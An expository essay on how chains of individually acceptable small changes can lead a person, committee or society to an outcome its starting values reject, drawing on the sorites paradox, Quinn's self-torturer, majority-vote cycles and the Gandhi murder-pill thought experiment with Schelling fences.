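# How Small, Acceptable Changes Can Lead Values Somewhere the Starting Values Would Reject

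## How acceptable steps can add up to a rejected outcome

A person or a society can change in small steps, accept each step as it comes, and end up somewhere it would have refused to go in a single move. Philosophers and economists have long worked on versions of this pattern, lawyers argue about it as the slippery slope, and psychologists have run experiments on it. Some researchers who think about advanced AI worry that AI systems, and the people who rely on them, could drift in the same way. Such a change can be interpreted as a gradual loss that the person never noticed, or as learning, in which case the early refusal came from not yet knowing better.

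Suppose a teacher loves the classroom and doesn't want to manage anyone. If someone asked her in her first year to give up teaching and run the school, she would say no. Then a colleague goes on leave, and she agrees to do the timetable for a term and finds she enjoys it. The next year she chairs a committee, and later she accepts a deputy's post that halves her teaching. Twelve years on, she is the head, has not taught for two years, and does not miss it. Each time, she preferred the offer to what she had at the time.

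### The question stated exactly

A chain is a series of states, each one small change away from the one before. She starts in state x₀, moves to x₁ after the first change, and so on up to xₙ. Her preferences may differ from state to state, so each state needs its own ranking. A ≻ᵢ B means that she prefers A to B when she is in state xᵢ.

- It is stepwise acceptable if xᵢ₊₁ ≻ᵢ xᵢ for every i from 0 to n − 1. At each state, the preferences of that state favour the next state over staying. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls such a chain an improvement sequence.)
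- It is directly rejected if x₀ ≻₀ xₙ. Her starting values, the preferences she holds at x₀, favour staying at x₀ when the direct comparison is between the first state and the last.

A person can accept every step and still reach an outcome that her starting values reject, as an example with three states shows. Let x₀ be full-time teaching, x₁ teaching plus running the timetable, and x₂ the headship. At x₀, a teacher ranks them x₁ ≻₀ x₀ ≻₀ x₂, so she takes on the timetable. She then finds that she likes organising things, so at x₁ she prefers the headship (x₂ ≻₁ x₁) and takes it, though her ranking at x₀ put it last. The two rankings don't contradict each other because her preferences are state-dependent, meaning that they change with the state she is in.

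Suppose instead that she had one ranking throughout, and that it was transitive, meaning that if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. She ranks x₁ above x₀, x₂ above x₁, and so on up the chain, so she must also rank xₙ above x₀, which makes direct rejection impossible. So when a chain meets both conditions, either the ranking changed or it was never transitive.

The first condition compares the next state only with staying in the current one. It describes a myopic chooser, who judges each step alone and ignores the later steps it makes likely. A foresighted chooser at x₀ who could see that x₁ would lead to x₂ would be choosing between x₀ and x₂, and would stay at x₀.

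### Four ways to get such a chain

Some chains are made of differences too small to matter individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) cites two cases from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington: an unwelcome task that must be done, though it never matters whether it is done today or tomorrow, and a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate makes to her weight. Suppose the dieter's box holds two hundred chocolates. Each one brings a little pleasure and no weight gain worth minding, so at every point she prefers eating the next one to stopping. But before she opened the box, she would have refused to eat all two hundred and gain the weight that comes with them. Her values have not changed. Transitivity fails because two hundred differences that she does not mind add up to one that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic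 Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for the general predicament in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

The teacher's chain works differently, because each step changes the person who will judge the next. Emigration can also change people in this way. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift closer to those of their new society. Someone who goes abroad for a year, extends the contract and then buys a house may prefer to stay at every point, judging by values that their time abroad has helped to form.

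A group can produce this kind of chain without any member changing their mind, because different majorities approve different steps. Here is how three committee members rank four options, from best to worst.

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ | x₃ |
| B | x₁ | x₀ | x₃ | x₂ |
| C | x₀ | x₃ | x₂ | x₁ |

The committee starts at x₀. A and B outvote C to move to x₁. A and C then outvote B to move to x₂, and B and C outvote A to move to x₃. Although a majority approves each move, all three members rank x₃ below x₀.

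This result extends beyond the example. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that when options vary along several dimensions, such as tax and defence spending, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that leave everyone worse off than some alternative would. The proof needs only the weak assumptions that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

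However, the theorem gives poor support to the fear that majorities will creep outward a little at a time. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that an agenda setter who wants to exploit it must know every voter's preferences, and that voters must be willing to vote for proposals they only barely prefer. They assume that each voter favours whichever option is closer to his own ideal point, and they locate the centre of opinion using the yolk. In two dimensions, this is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. When the yolk is small, moving policy away from the centre typically takes an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly back and forth. Limiting each vote to a short move makes outward movement harder still, and increasingly hard the further out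 policy gets. This all assumes that the voters' ideal points stay fixed, because if each new policy shifts what people want, the centre moves too.

Feld and colleagues also describe a simple safeguard. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings the status quo into the voting last, so the final vote is directly between the surviving proposal and the starting point. In the committee above, x₃ would lose that vote three to zero.

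Losing the ability to go back can also lead to a rejected outcome. On its own, it cannot produce a chain that meets both conditions, because a chooser with one transitive ranking who takes only steps she prefers cannot finish below x₀. But a step can make staying put worse later. Suppose the teacher gives up her classroom post for a trial year as deputy, someone else takes the post, and then the school abolishes the deputy's job. She still ranks the headship below her old classroom post, but she prefers it to unemployment, so she takes it. Strictly, this chain breaks the first condition, because she never preferred losing the deputy's job to keeping it, although she agreed to every step she was asked to decide on.

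Being able to return is also different from wanting to. The dieter would like to go back but cannot un-eat the chocolates. The committee can go back whenever somebody proposes it. The head teacher could probably go back to classroom teaching but doesn't want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on the very long-run future, similarly observes that in some central cases of lock-in (an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely), those in power could change course but won't.

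### The sorites paradox

The two ends of a series can differ even when no single step seems to make a real difference. The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle named after the word for a heap, illustrates this. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and by the same reasoning a million grains do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the puzzle requires a series ordered along some dimension, neighbours that differ slightly or not noticeably, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. It relies on tolerance, the apparent rule that if a vague word applies to one of two neighbours, it also applies to the other. The argument also works in reverse, from a million grains down to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument is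 flawed, but they disagree about where. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one of the premises is false. Supervaluationists hold that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that the grains make a heap, so the premises cannot all be true.

On either account, even if each item in the series is hardly different from the one before, it does not follow that xₙ is hardly different from x₀. For the same reason, approving every step does not amount to approving the end result. Nor does a large difference between the start and the end show that one particular step was bad. This gives the dieter little practical help, because she cannot find the boundary, if one exists, and wherever she decides to stop, one chocolate more or fewer would have seemed just as reasonable.

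### Changed values, changed beliefs, changed circumstances

A person's choices can change without a change in what they value. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because he likes chocolates and believes there are some inside. When he learns that the box is empty, he loses interest in it. He still likes chocolates as much as before, and only his belief about where they are has changed. Circumstances can also change what people choose without changing their values. For example, a person who hands over his wallet at gunpoint still values money.

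Genuine changes of value come in several forms. In Ammann's examples, Anna gives up meat because she has changed her view of the moral standing of animals, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

This distinction affects how much weight the head teacher's early refusal deserves. Perhaps she refused the headship in her first year because she thought heads do nothing for pupils, and later learned that they do a great deal. In that case, her values may never have changed, and she refused because she had the facts wrong. Or perhaps her circumstances changed, and she needed a bigger salary once she had a family. Or perhaps she used to care about teaching for its own sake and now cares about running things.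 One way to tell these apart is to imagine her first-year self with the head's knowledge of the job and the head's circumstances, but with her own original preferences. If she would then accept the headship, no change of values is needed to explain the chain, but if she would still refuse, her values have changed.

The test is harder to apply in practice, because people tend to learn facts and acquire new tastes together. Nobody can learn what running a school is like while keeping her preferences fixed. A more general objection is that surface values change while some deeper value, such as pleasure, stays fixed and explains every change. Ammann replies that anyone can always posit such a value, so it has no explanatory power. Knowing that someone seeks pleasure, for example, doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. This reply seems right against the general claim, but a deeper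 value can still explain particular changes, as with the yellow box.

### Path dependence and mere change

A chain of changes does not by itself show that the route affected the outcome. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) adds that history can affect the next step without affecting where things settle in the long run. His example is the settlement of the American West. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people would have gone from Ohio to California eventually, with or without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

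Page models this with urns. An urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned along with another of the same colour. If the first draw is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises to two in three. Over many draws the proportions settle, but they can settle anywhere, and the early draws strongly influence where. If the added ball is always of the *opposite* colour, a maroon first draw cuts the chance of a second to one in three. History still affects the next draw, but in the long run this urn always returns to half and half. Page also cites a general theorem that if a process has finitely many states, has fixed rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, its long-run pattern is the same whatever happened early on. Losing the ability to go back matters because it breaks the last of those conditions.

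Ammann counts a change as a genuine change of value only if it could have taken a different direction; otherwise it is better to speak of a value that was there all along and has now unfolded. She describes a child who hates all violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a strong state with a monopoly of force keeps the peace. If the teacher would have become a head by almost any route, the timetable had little to do with it. If she became one only because a colleague went on leave, it is harder to say that this was what she wanted all along. However, convergence does not prove that people have learned something, because many routes can lead to the same bad outcome as well as to the truth.

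### By whose standard

The dieter minds her new weight by the same values she had before she opened the box, and every committee member still ranks x₃ below x₀, so it hardly matters whether their earlier or later selves judge the outcome. It matters once the values themselves have changed. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. As Old Person, he had preferred not to have New Person's preferences, but as New Person he had them and approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly with further questions about who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf.

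One option is to judge the outcome by the starting values, which have the advantage that the chain has not yet influenced them. But always judging by them would mean rejecting much of ordinary growing up. It also gives odd results when a person plans ahead. An example published by Oxford University Press involves a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its owner turns eighty. Someone who loves Disney World now and counts only his present values would pay a high price for the pass, even though he expects to care little about it by the time he can use it.

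The head teacher's final values are informed by experience of running a school, which her first-year self lacked. But the steps being judged also produced her approval of the outcome, and a person who had gradually become cruel might be equally content with the result. Someone could average the two sets of values, but they would have to choose the weights, and Old Person and New Person might not agree on those either.

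That leaves a standard outside both, such as a moral truth that holds whatever anyone prefers. It would settle the matter if people could apply it without relying on a particular point of view. Ullmann-Margalit calls the resources that a person draws on in deciding the "rationality base", and these resources belong to the person's current mindset. So anyone who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a transforming choice has to do so from the mindset that the choice will change (Oxford University Press, 2021). Some things about the end of a chain can be checked from any point along it. The head's old friends can find out whether the pupils learn more than they used to, but they have no comparable way to find out whether she ought to miss teaching.

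## The self-torturer, whose preferences stay fixed

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a harsher version of the dieter's predicament. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little with each setting that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he can leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it back.

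If he advances every week, he earns $520,000 a year. After 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, he reaches the top setting with $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that, as White (2015) notes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, he would give back all the money to return to 0.

The self-torturer can foresee all of this, because Quinn lets him try out and compare different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to its place. He can feel setting 1,000 in the first week and know that he would not accept it for $10 million, and nineteen years later he still thinks it a bad bargain. His preferences stay the same throughout, unlike the head teacher's, which changed on her way to the headship. Quinn thought that most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's everyday examples, which include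 one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette, and the pleasant idle moments that can add up to a wasted life.

### Why his preferences run in a circle

The puzzle needs only a few assumptions, which Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) set out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*.

- He prefers more money to less and less pain to more, and none of his other preferences bear on the choice.
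- Neighbouring settings feel the same to him.
- Some settings are so painful that he would rather be at 0 than live with them, however much money came with them.

The symbol xₖ stands for life at setting k with the money earned so far. The first two assumptions give xₖ₊₁ ≻ xₖ for every k from 0 to 999, because the next setting feels the same and pays more. The third gives x₀ ≻ x₁₀₀₀. The symbol ≻ needs no subscript, since he has the same preferences at every setting. So his preferences must be intransitive, like the dieter's, though each one looks ordinary. They form a circle because "feels the same as" is not transitive. Setting 0 feels the same as 1, and 1 feels the same as 2, but 0 feels very different from 1,000.

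Under standard rational choice theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Utility can't rise at each of a thousand steps and end lower than it began, so by this theory the man is irrational. A common argument for this verdict is the money pump. Suppose he could pay to return to 0. At setting 1,000 he would gladly give back the $10 million plus, say, $1,000 of his savings, and at 0 he would have the same reasons as before to start again. Each round would put him through nineteen years of increasing pain and leave him $1,000 poorer.

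MacIntosh replies in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that he may be right, but this doesn't help the self-torturer much. His preferences between neighbouring settings take him to 1,000, which he would never pick if he were choosing one setting from the whole dial.

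### Stopping where he planned to stop

Quinn accepts that the man's preferences are intransitive. His advice is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. To find one, the man can ignore most of the dial. Suppose he considers only every twenty-fifth setting, and these are far enough apart to feel different. He can then rank them in the ordinary way, and perhaps 25 comes out best, with a faint ache and $250,000. He plans to stop at 25, and when he gets there, he stops. Philosophers call this resolute choice: keeping to an earlier plan even when present preferences favour departing from it. (A stopping point that is conspicuous as well as fixed in advance is known as a Schelling fence.)

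At 25, however, he still prefers 26, which feels the same and pays another $10,000. On the usual view, a rational person does what he prefers, so if he should stop anyway, the plan must have some authority of its own. Quinn accepted this. *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (Elson, 2016) quotes his conclusion that rational choice has a "quasi-deontological aspect". A plan can bind a person somewhat as a promise does, even when breaking it would get him more of what he wants.

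The philosopher Michael Bratman defends the plan by appeal to regret. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report his argument, the man at 25 should expect that if he abandons his intention, he will probably go all the way to 1,000, because someone who doesn't keep to this decision has little reason to keep to any later one. He would regret that, so he should stop now.

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why the self-torturer should expect to slide. Several settings above 25 are acceptable, he has full control of the dial, and he knows the top is unbearable. If he goes on to 26 and stops there, he ends up $10,000 richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. They make the same objection to MacIntosh's proposal that he pick a stopping point at random from a safe region of the dial. If the random number is 25 and he stops at 26, he has still done well.

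They are right that one extra step need not be a mistake. But his reason for going from 25 to 26 applies equally at 26, and if he acts on it whenever it applies, he will keep going, as Bratman predicts. Setting a fixed stopping point is therefore good advice for anyone who doubts he will stop without one.

### Denying that every step is harmless

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) reject the assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe the argument, the man now experiences the settings in different orders during the trial period and describes each with a phrase such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". At the end he receives a record of how often he used each description at each setting. Since he can easily tell the first setting from the last, the frequencies must change somewhere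 between neighbours. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent, while for the next setting the figures are 96 and 4.

These changes cannot all be zero. If he never calls setting 0 unbearable and always calls setting 1,000 unbearable, he becomes more likely to use that description by an average of a tenth of a percentage point per step. So even though he feels no difference between two neighbouring settings, he has evidence that the higher one tends to hurt a little more. He should weigh this expected extra pain against the $10,000, and at some point it will outweigh the money. Arntzenius and McCarthy can allow that the early steps are worth taking, and they can also explain that the agony built up through differences that were there all along.

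Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the man has to care about the record. Perhaps he cares only about how he feels right now, and even if he would describe two settings differently on other occasions, he may feel no difference between them today.

They also describe a smoker, for whom there may be no tipping point. Suppose that each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of triggering lung cancer, so every choice is like the one before. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, to pick a figure for illustration, smoking twenty a day for forty years (292,000 cigarettes) would carry about a 95 per cent chance of triggering cancer. The smoker thinks the pleasure isn't worth a risk that large, but he also thinks the next cigarette is always worth its own tiny risk.

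Standard theory can identify his mistake. Let p be the chance that one cigarette causes cancer, L the badness of the cancer and u the pleasure of one cigarette. If n cigarettes are not worth the risk, then nu < L(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). The overall chance, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is never more than np, so nu < npL, and u < pL. The first cigarette was therefore already not worth the risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman object to this kind of result because it implies that a person with stable preferences may rationally smoke always or never, but not smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, which seems perfectly rational to them. A defender of the theory could answer that smoking a few is a mistake, but one so small that it hardly deserves criticism.

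The theory is harder to defend when someone faces just one of the steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman raise the payment to $100,000 and imagine a man called Barry, whose chronic back pain hurts as much as the setting at which the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him that sum for a single injection that will make his back worse by less than he can detect. He would be foolish to refuse. But standard theory treats a step the same whether it comes alone or in a series, so if the self-torturer should refuse the next step, Barry should refuse the injection.

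Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, also defend transitivity, and they explain why the steps are so tempting. They argue that a story in which no step ever perceptibly increases the pain contradicts itself. If each step adds a little pain, the man is choosing by similarity. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, he ignores that respect and decides by the other. He ignores the small difference in pain between settings 400 and 401 and takes the money, but he can't ignore the large difference between settings 0 and 1,000.

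This shortcut saves effort and loses almost nothing in a single choice such as Barry's, but over a thousand choices the small losses it ignores add up. So Voorhoeve and Binmore can accept that people choose this way while holding that a rational person will revise his preferences once he sees where they lead. He still has to decide which steps to refuse.

### Projects with no exact finishing line

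Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer's preferences are fine as they are, and that a series of choices can be irrational even if none of the individual choices is. They discuss vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. For example, someone writing a book might put down the newspaper to get back to work. Reading one more article would not have stopped her from finishing the book, and neither would any other single article. But if she had kept reading whenever she preferred to, she would never have finished it.

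They contrast this with buying milk on a route home that passes seven shops selling it. No particular shop matters at the start, but anyone who walks past the first six has to buy milk at the seventh. The writer has to work often enough to finish her book, but there is never a moment at which she must work or fail.

Tenenbaum and Raffman require a person to do enough over the whole period to carry out her project. They permit her to work on it at a given moment even when she would prefer to do something else, though she usually doesn't have to. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. He may stop turning the dial to limit his pain, even though he prefers the next setting, but he may not refuse to turn it at all, because he also has to make enough money. He is rational if he stops at a setting that serves both projects acceptably.

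This gives the sensible answer about Barry, who faces only one injection and so has no reason to turn down the money. It also fits another of their cases, in which an amnesiac self-torturer forgets each step after taking it, blames his pain on an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational each time he accepts, even if he ends up in agony, because he never knows that he is in a series.

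The drawback of the proposal is that it doesn't identify a best place to stop. If the man wants as much money as possible and a life with no pain at all, Tenenbaum and Raffman can tell him only that he must revise one of these aims, and there may be no procedure for deciding which. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell questions the proposal's starting point, arguing that a person's interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If less pain is always better, the man is not aiming for a vaguely defined "relatively pain-free" life, and standard theory has no trouble with an aim that comes in degrees.

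### A best setting that nobody can find

Elson develops a similar thought into a defence of standard theory, using the reasoning about heaps. In his example, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a trail. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a smaller pile, so starting a little later always seems harmless, and by nightfall there is no cairn. In the exact version of the case, a cairn takes 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Each stone takes half an hour, which means missing television worth 4 units, and there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a net gain of 140 units. When the number of stones needed is vague, it becomes unclear when he must start, but it is still false that he can always wait.

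Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the self-torturer's problem is of this kind. They said he is asking whether each small increase is worth the money, not where bearable pain ends. Elson agrees that this is his question but thinks it has a blurred boundary too. In Elson's exact version, the money is worth 5 units per setting, and the pain subtracts about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. His functions give these values, rounded to whole units.

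| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 11 | 55 | 23 | 32 |
| 15 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97 | −17 |

The man should stop at 10. Elson calls the functions arbitrary, and they concentrate the agony at the dial's lowest settings, but other functions would give a curve of the same shape. If the early steps are worth taking and the end is worse than the start, the net value has to peak somewhere in between. This also answers one of Tenenbaum and Raffman's worries, that the man might come to regret the whole series before he meets a step not worth taking. That cannot happen if one scale measures both money and pain, because the total cannot fall below zero unless some step lowers it.

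Real preferences are less exact, so instead of a single peak there is a range of settings where it is unclear whether another step is worth it. No setting in the range is clearly better than the others, but every setting outside it is worse than some setting inside. Elson advises advancing a few times and then stopping anywhere in the range. At some setting another step is not worth taking, even if nobody can say which, so standard theory does not imply that the man should go to 1,000.

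But Elson sets aside part of Quinn's original puzzle by assuming that each setting may hurt slightly but perceptibly more than the last. If the man can't perceive the increase, Elson finds it hard to see how he could justify refusing $10,000, because pain is bad only insofar as it feels bad. Elson says nobody has yet given a full account of that version.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, tries to keep more of Quinn's description. He grants that advancing would always satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but he denies that the man always ought to advance. He argues that a person ought to do something only if he can do it without responding inappropriately to his reasons, and that at some settings the man can't advance without doing so. This preserves the appeal of every step, but someone at the dial would still need to know when taking the money becomes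 an inappropriate response.

### Environmental damage

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to environmental damage. Andreou argues that a single agent, or a group that agrees on everything, can do the same damage that is often blamed on conflicting interests, where a polluter keeps the gains and others bear most of the harm. Imagine a family that owns a lake and a small factory beside it. Each barrel of waste dumped in the lake saves money and makes no noticeable difference to the water. After several thousand barrels the fish are dead, and the family would give back all the savings to have the lake as it was. The family agreed about every barrel, so better cooperation would not have prevented the damage.

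The reply from expected harm seems stronger here than it does for pain. The self-torturer can insist that only what he feels matters, but the family cares about the fish, and a chemist can measure what each barrel adds to the water. Kagan (2011) discusses the version with many people, in which enough acts of one kind produce a bad result although no single act seems to make a difference. Arntzenius and McCarthy also apply their reply to such moral puzzles.

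Andreou also uses the self-torturer as a model of procrastination, according to the abstract of *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*. The procrastinator prefers each further indulgence to working toward his goals, finds no clear point at which it is best to stop, and regrets the indulgences when his goals fail.

### What accepting every step shows

If Quinn is right, or Tenenbaum and Raffman are, each acceptance could have been reasonable on its own, even though the series ended badly. If Arntzenius and McCarthy, Voorhoeve and Binmore, or Elson are right, some of the acceptances were mistakes, but they felt no different from the sound ones. On any of these accounts, it would be wrong to call the result learning, because the self-torturer still has the values he started with and judges the result a disaster by them.

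He could protect himself by comparing the next setting with 0 instead of with his current one, which the weekly trial allows. But in Elson's figures, setting 15 is still better than 0, so a man who advances as long as the next setting is better than 0 would stop at 15, with a net gain of 2 units. He would have gained 33 by stopping at 10.

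## Gandhi and the murder pill, where each step changes the chooser

The self-torturer hates setting 1,000 as much when he reaches it as he did in the first week. In a thought experiment from the discussion forum LessWrong, a man moves just as far from where he started but ends up not minding. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) described a hypothetical pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing his other values. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things his current self could not accept. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) divided the pill into small doses.

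Alexander's Gandhi turns down $1 million to take the full murder pill. Then he gets an offer of $1 million for a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. Gandhi accepts, and the same offer comes again. (One reader of the post noted that the pill strictly removes one percentage point, on a scale from 100 down to 0. If it removed 1 per cent of whatever was left, Gandhi would still have about 37 points after a hundred pills.)

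Suppose that Gandhi at 100 would go down to 95 for $5 million but no further, because below 95 he can't be sure of living by his ideals. But Gandhi at 95 decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but he could live with being at 90. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi would accept dropping up to five points. Gandhi at 95 then goes down to 90, Gandhi at 90 goes down to 85, and so on until he reaches 0 and kills without hesitation.

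As with the head teacher, each Gandhi can have a consistent ranking of his own. The chain is possible because each Gandhi tolerates a drop of five points from his current level, so his limit moves down with him and he never gets closer to it.

### Three ways to face the offers

The calculation below uses Alexander's numbers to find where different kinds of Gandhi would stop, though Alexander doesn't do this calculation himself. It assumes that Gandhi will give up as many as five points at $1 million each, that he won't give up six for any sum, and that the offers end the first time he refuses one.

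A myopic Gandhi considers only the next pill. Losing one point is well within his tolerance, so he takes the pill at every level and ends at 0 with $100 million.

If Gandhi swears an oath to take only five pills and keeps it, he stops at 95 with $5 million. This is the best available result by his starting values.

A foresighted Gandhi can predict what his later selves will do, even though no oath binds them. Game theorists would solve his problem by backward induction, starting from the last possible decision and working back to the first.

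- At 0, he has no reluctance left to sell.
- At any level from 1 to 5, taking the next pill means ending at 0. That costs him five points at most, so he takes it.
- At 6, the next pill would put him at 5, and from there he would slide to 0. He would lose six points, so he refuses.
- At 7, the next pill puts him at 6, where he knows he will stop, so he takes it. Levels 8 to 11 also slide to 6.
- At 12, he would slide to 6 and lose six points, so he refuses.

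The pattern repeats, so every multiple of 6 is a stopping point. Gandhi starts at 100, takes four pills, and stops at 96.

| Gandhi | Pills taken | Final level | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 100 | 0 | $100 million |
| Bound by an oath | 5 | 95 | $5 million |
| Foresighted, with no oath | 4 | 96 | $4 million |

The foresighted Gandhi would like to stop at 95 but can't, because once there he would carry on to 90. Without an oath, he misses out on $1 million. If he had started at 96, he would have refused the first pill and missed out on $5 million.

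Economists have found the same pattern in politics. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, show that a social arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that enough people would prefer are unstable. They also find that people often resist changes that would make society more efficient, because of the further changes that would follow. Similarly, Gandhi at 96 would welcome one more pill if it were the last, but he turns it down because it wouldn't be. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) considers voters who reason this way about their own voting rules, and who may reject a better rule because it could lead to one worse than the rule they have.

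One of Alexander's readers suggested that Gandhi should treat a decision to take one pill as a decision to go all the way down the slope. That is right for a myopic Gandhi but too pessimistic for a foresighted one, since his first pill leads only to 96.

### What the foresighted Gandhi has to know

His success depends on knowing where the offers end. By the same reasoning, he should take five pills and stop if 95 are available, but take none if there are 96. The extra pill reduces his earnings by $5 million, even though he will never reach it.

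If there were no last pill and no lowest level, Gandhi would have nowhere to start his reasoning. Stopping points six apart would still make sense, because each Gandhi who stopped would be right to think that going on would take him six points lower. But the stopping points could be 100, 94, 88 and so on, or 99, 93, 87 and so on, or any of the four other series with the same spacing. He could not work out by reasoning alone which of the six series his later selves were following.

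Gandhi also has to be right about his later selves' foresight. If Gandhi at 96 is shortsighted, he will take the fifth pill and go on to 0. A Gandhi at 100 who expects this should refuse the first pill. If he is unsure, he has to weigh a gain of $4 million against the loss of everything he stands for, and he should refuse unless he is very confident that his later self will have the foresight to stop at 96.

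Overconfidence can also lead Gandhi astray. At 96, he refuses the next pill only because he expects to slide to 90 if he takes it. If he comes to believe he has the willpower to stop at 95, he will take it and then find that he no longer wants to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman asked why the self-torturer, who has full control of the dial, should expect to keep turning it. Gandhi has a better reason to expect to keep taking pills, because they change what he will want.

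### Why a conspicuous line holds

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit to stopping at a certain point on the slope. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without discussing it, because it stands out and they expect each other to notice it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a museum might both go to the main entrance, though any other spot would work as well if they both chose it. A Schelling fence is a Schelling point that people credibly commit to defending. The people may be different groups, or one person at different times.

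A conspicuous line may be a better choice than the one that seems ideal, because Gandhi can recalculate the ideal line after his values change. Gandhi at 100 works out that 95 is ideal, but if Gandhi at 95 repeats the calculation with his new values, he gets 90, and the first calculation no longer gives him a reason to stop at 95. Alexander notes that he would be itching to make a new commitment at 90, by the same method that gave him the first.

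A conspicuous line is credible because it has few rivals nearby. One of Alexander's readers explained this using the case of someone who defends a position against an opponent. Anyone can claim that they will defend their line no matter what, so the claim proves little. But if the line is conspicuous, both sides can see that a defender who gives way will lose everything up to the next conspicuous line, if there is one. The opponent therefore knows that the defender has a reason to hold on.

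Another reader complained that Gandhi's line is not a Schelling point, because he picks it arbitrarily and it matters to nobody else. The claim that it matters to nobody else seems wrong. Gandhi's later selves have to agree on where to stop and cannot negotiate with the earlier ones, so they face the same problem as the friends in the museum. The complaint that the line is arbitrary is harder to answer, since 95 is a fairly round number but so is 90. The line that stands out is 100, no pills at all, but choosing it would cost Gandhi the $5 million that made the first pills attractive. People who give up drinking often face this choice. Two drinks a week may be better than none, but a limit of none is much easier to tell apart from the limits near it.

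### Commitments that a later self will keep

Even a conspicuous line may not stop a man whose values have changed. Precommitment means committing in advance to a future choice in a way that makes it hard to back out. The self-torturer's plan was a mild form of this, but he still wanted the same things when he had to follow it, whereas Gandhi's commitment has to bind a later self who disagrees with him.

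The oath might hold Gandhi to his limit of five pills. If the pill affects only his reluctance to kill, as in erratio's version, then Gandhi with 95 percent of that reluctance values his word as much as ever. He would stop at five out of honesty, although he would no longer choose that limit for the sake of peace. The oath works only as long as no step in the chain weakens his honesty.

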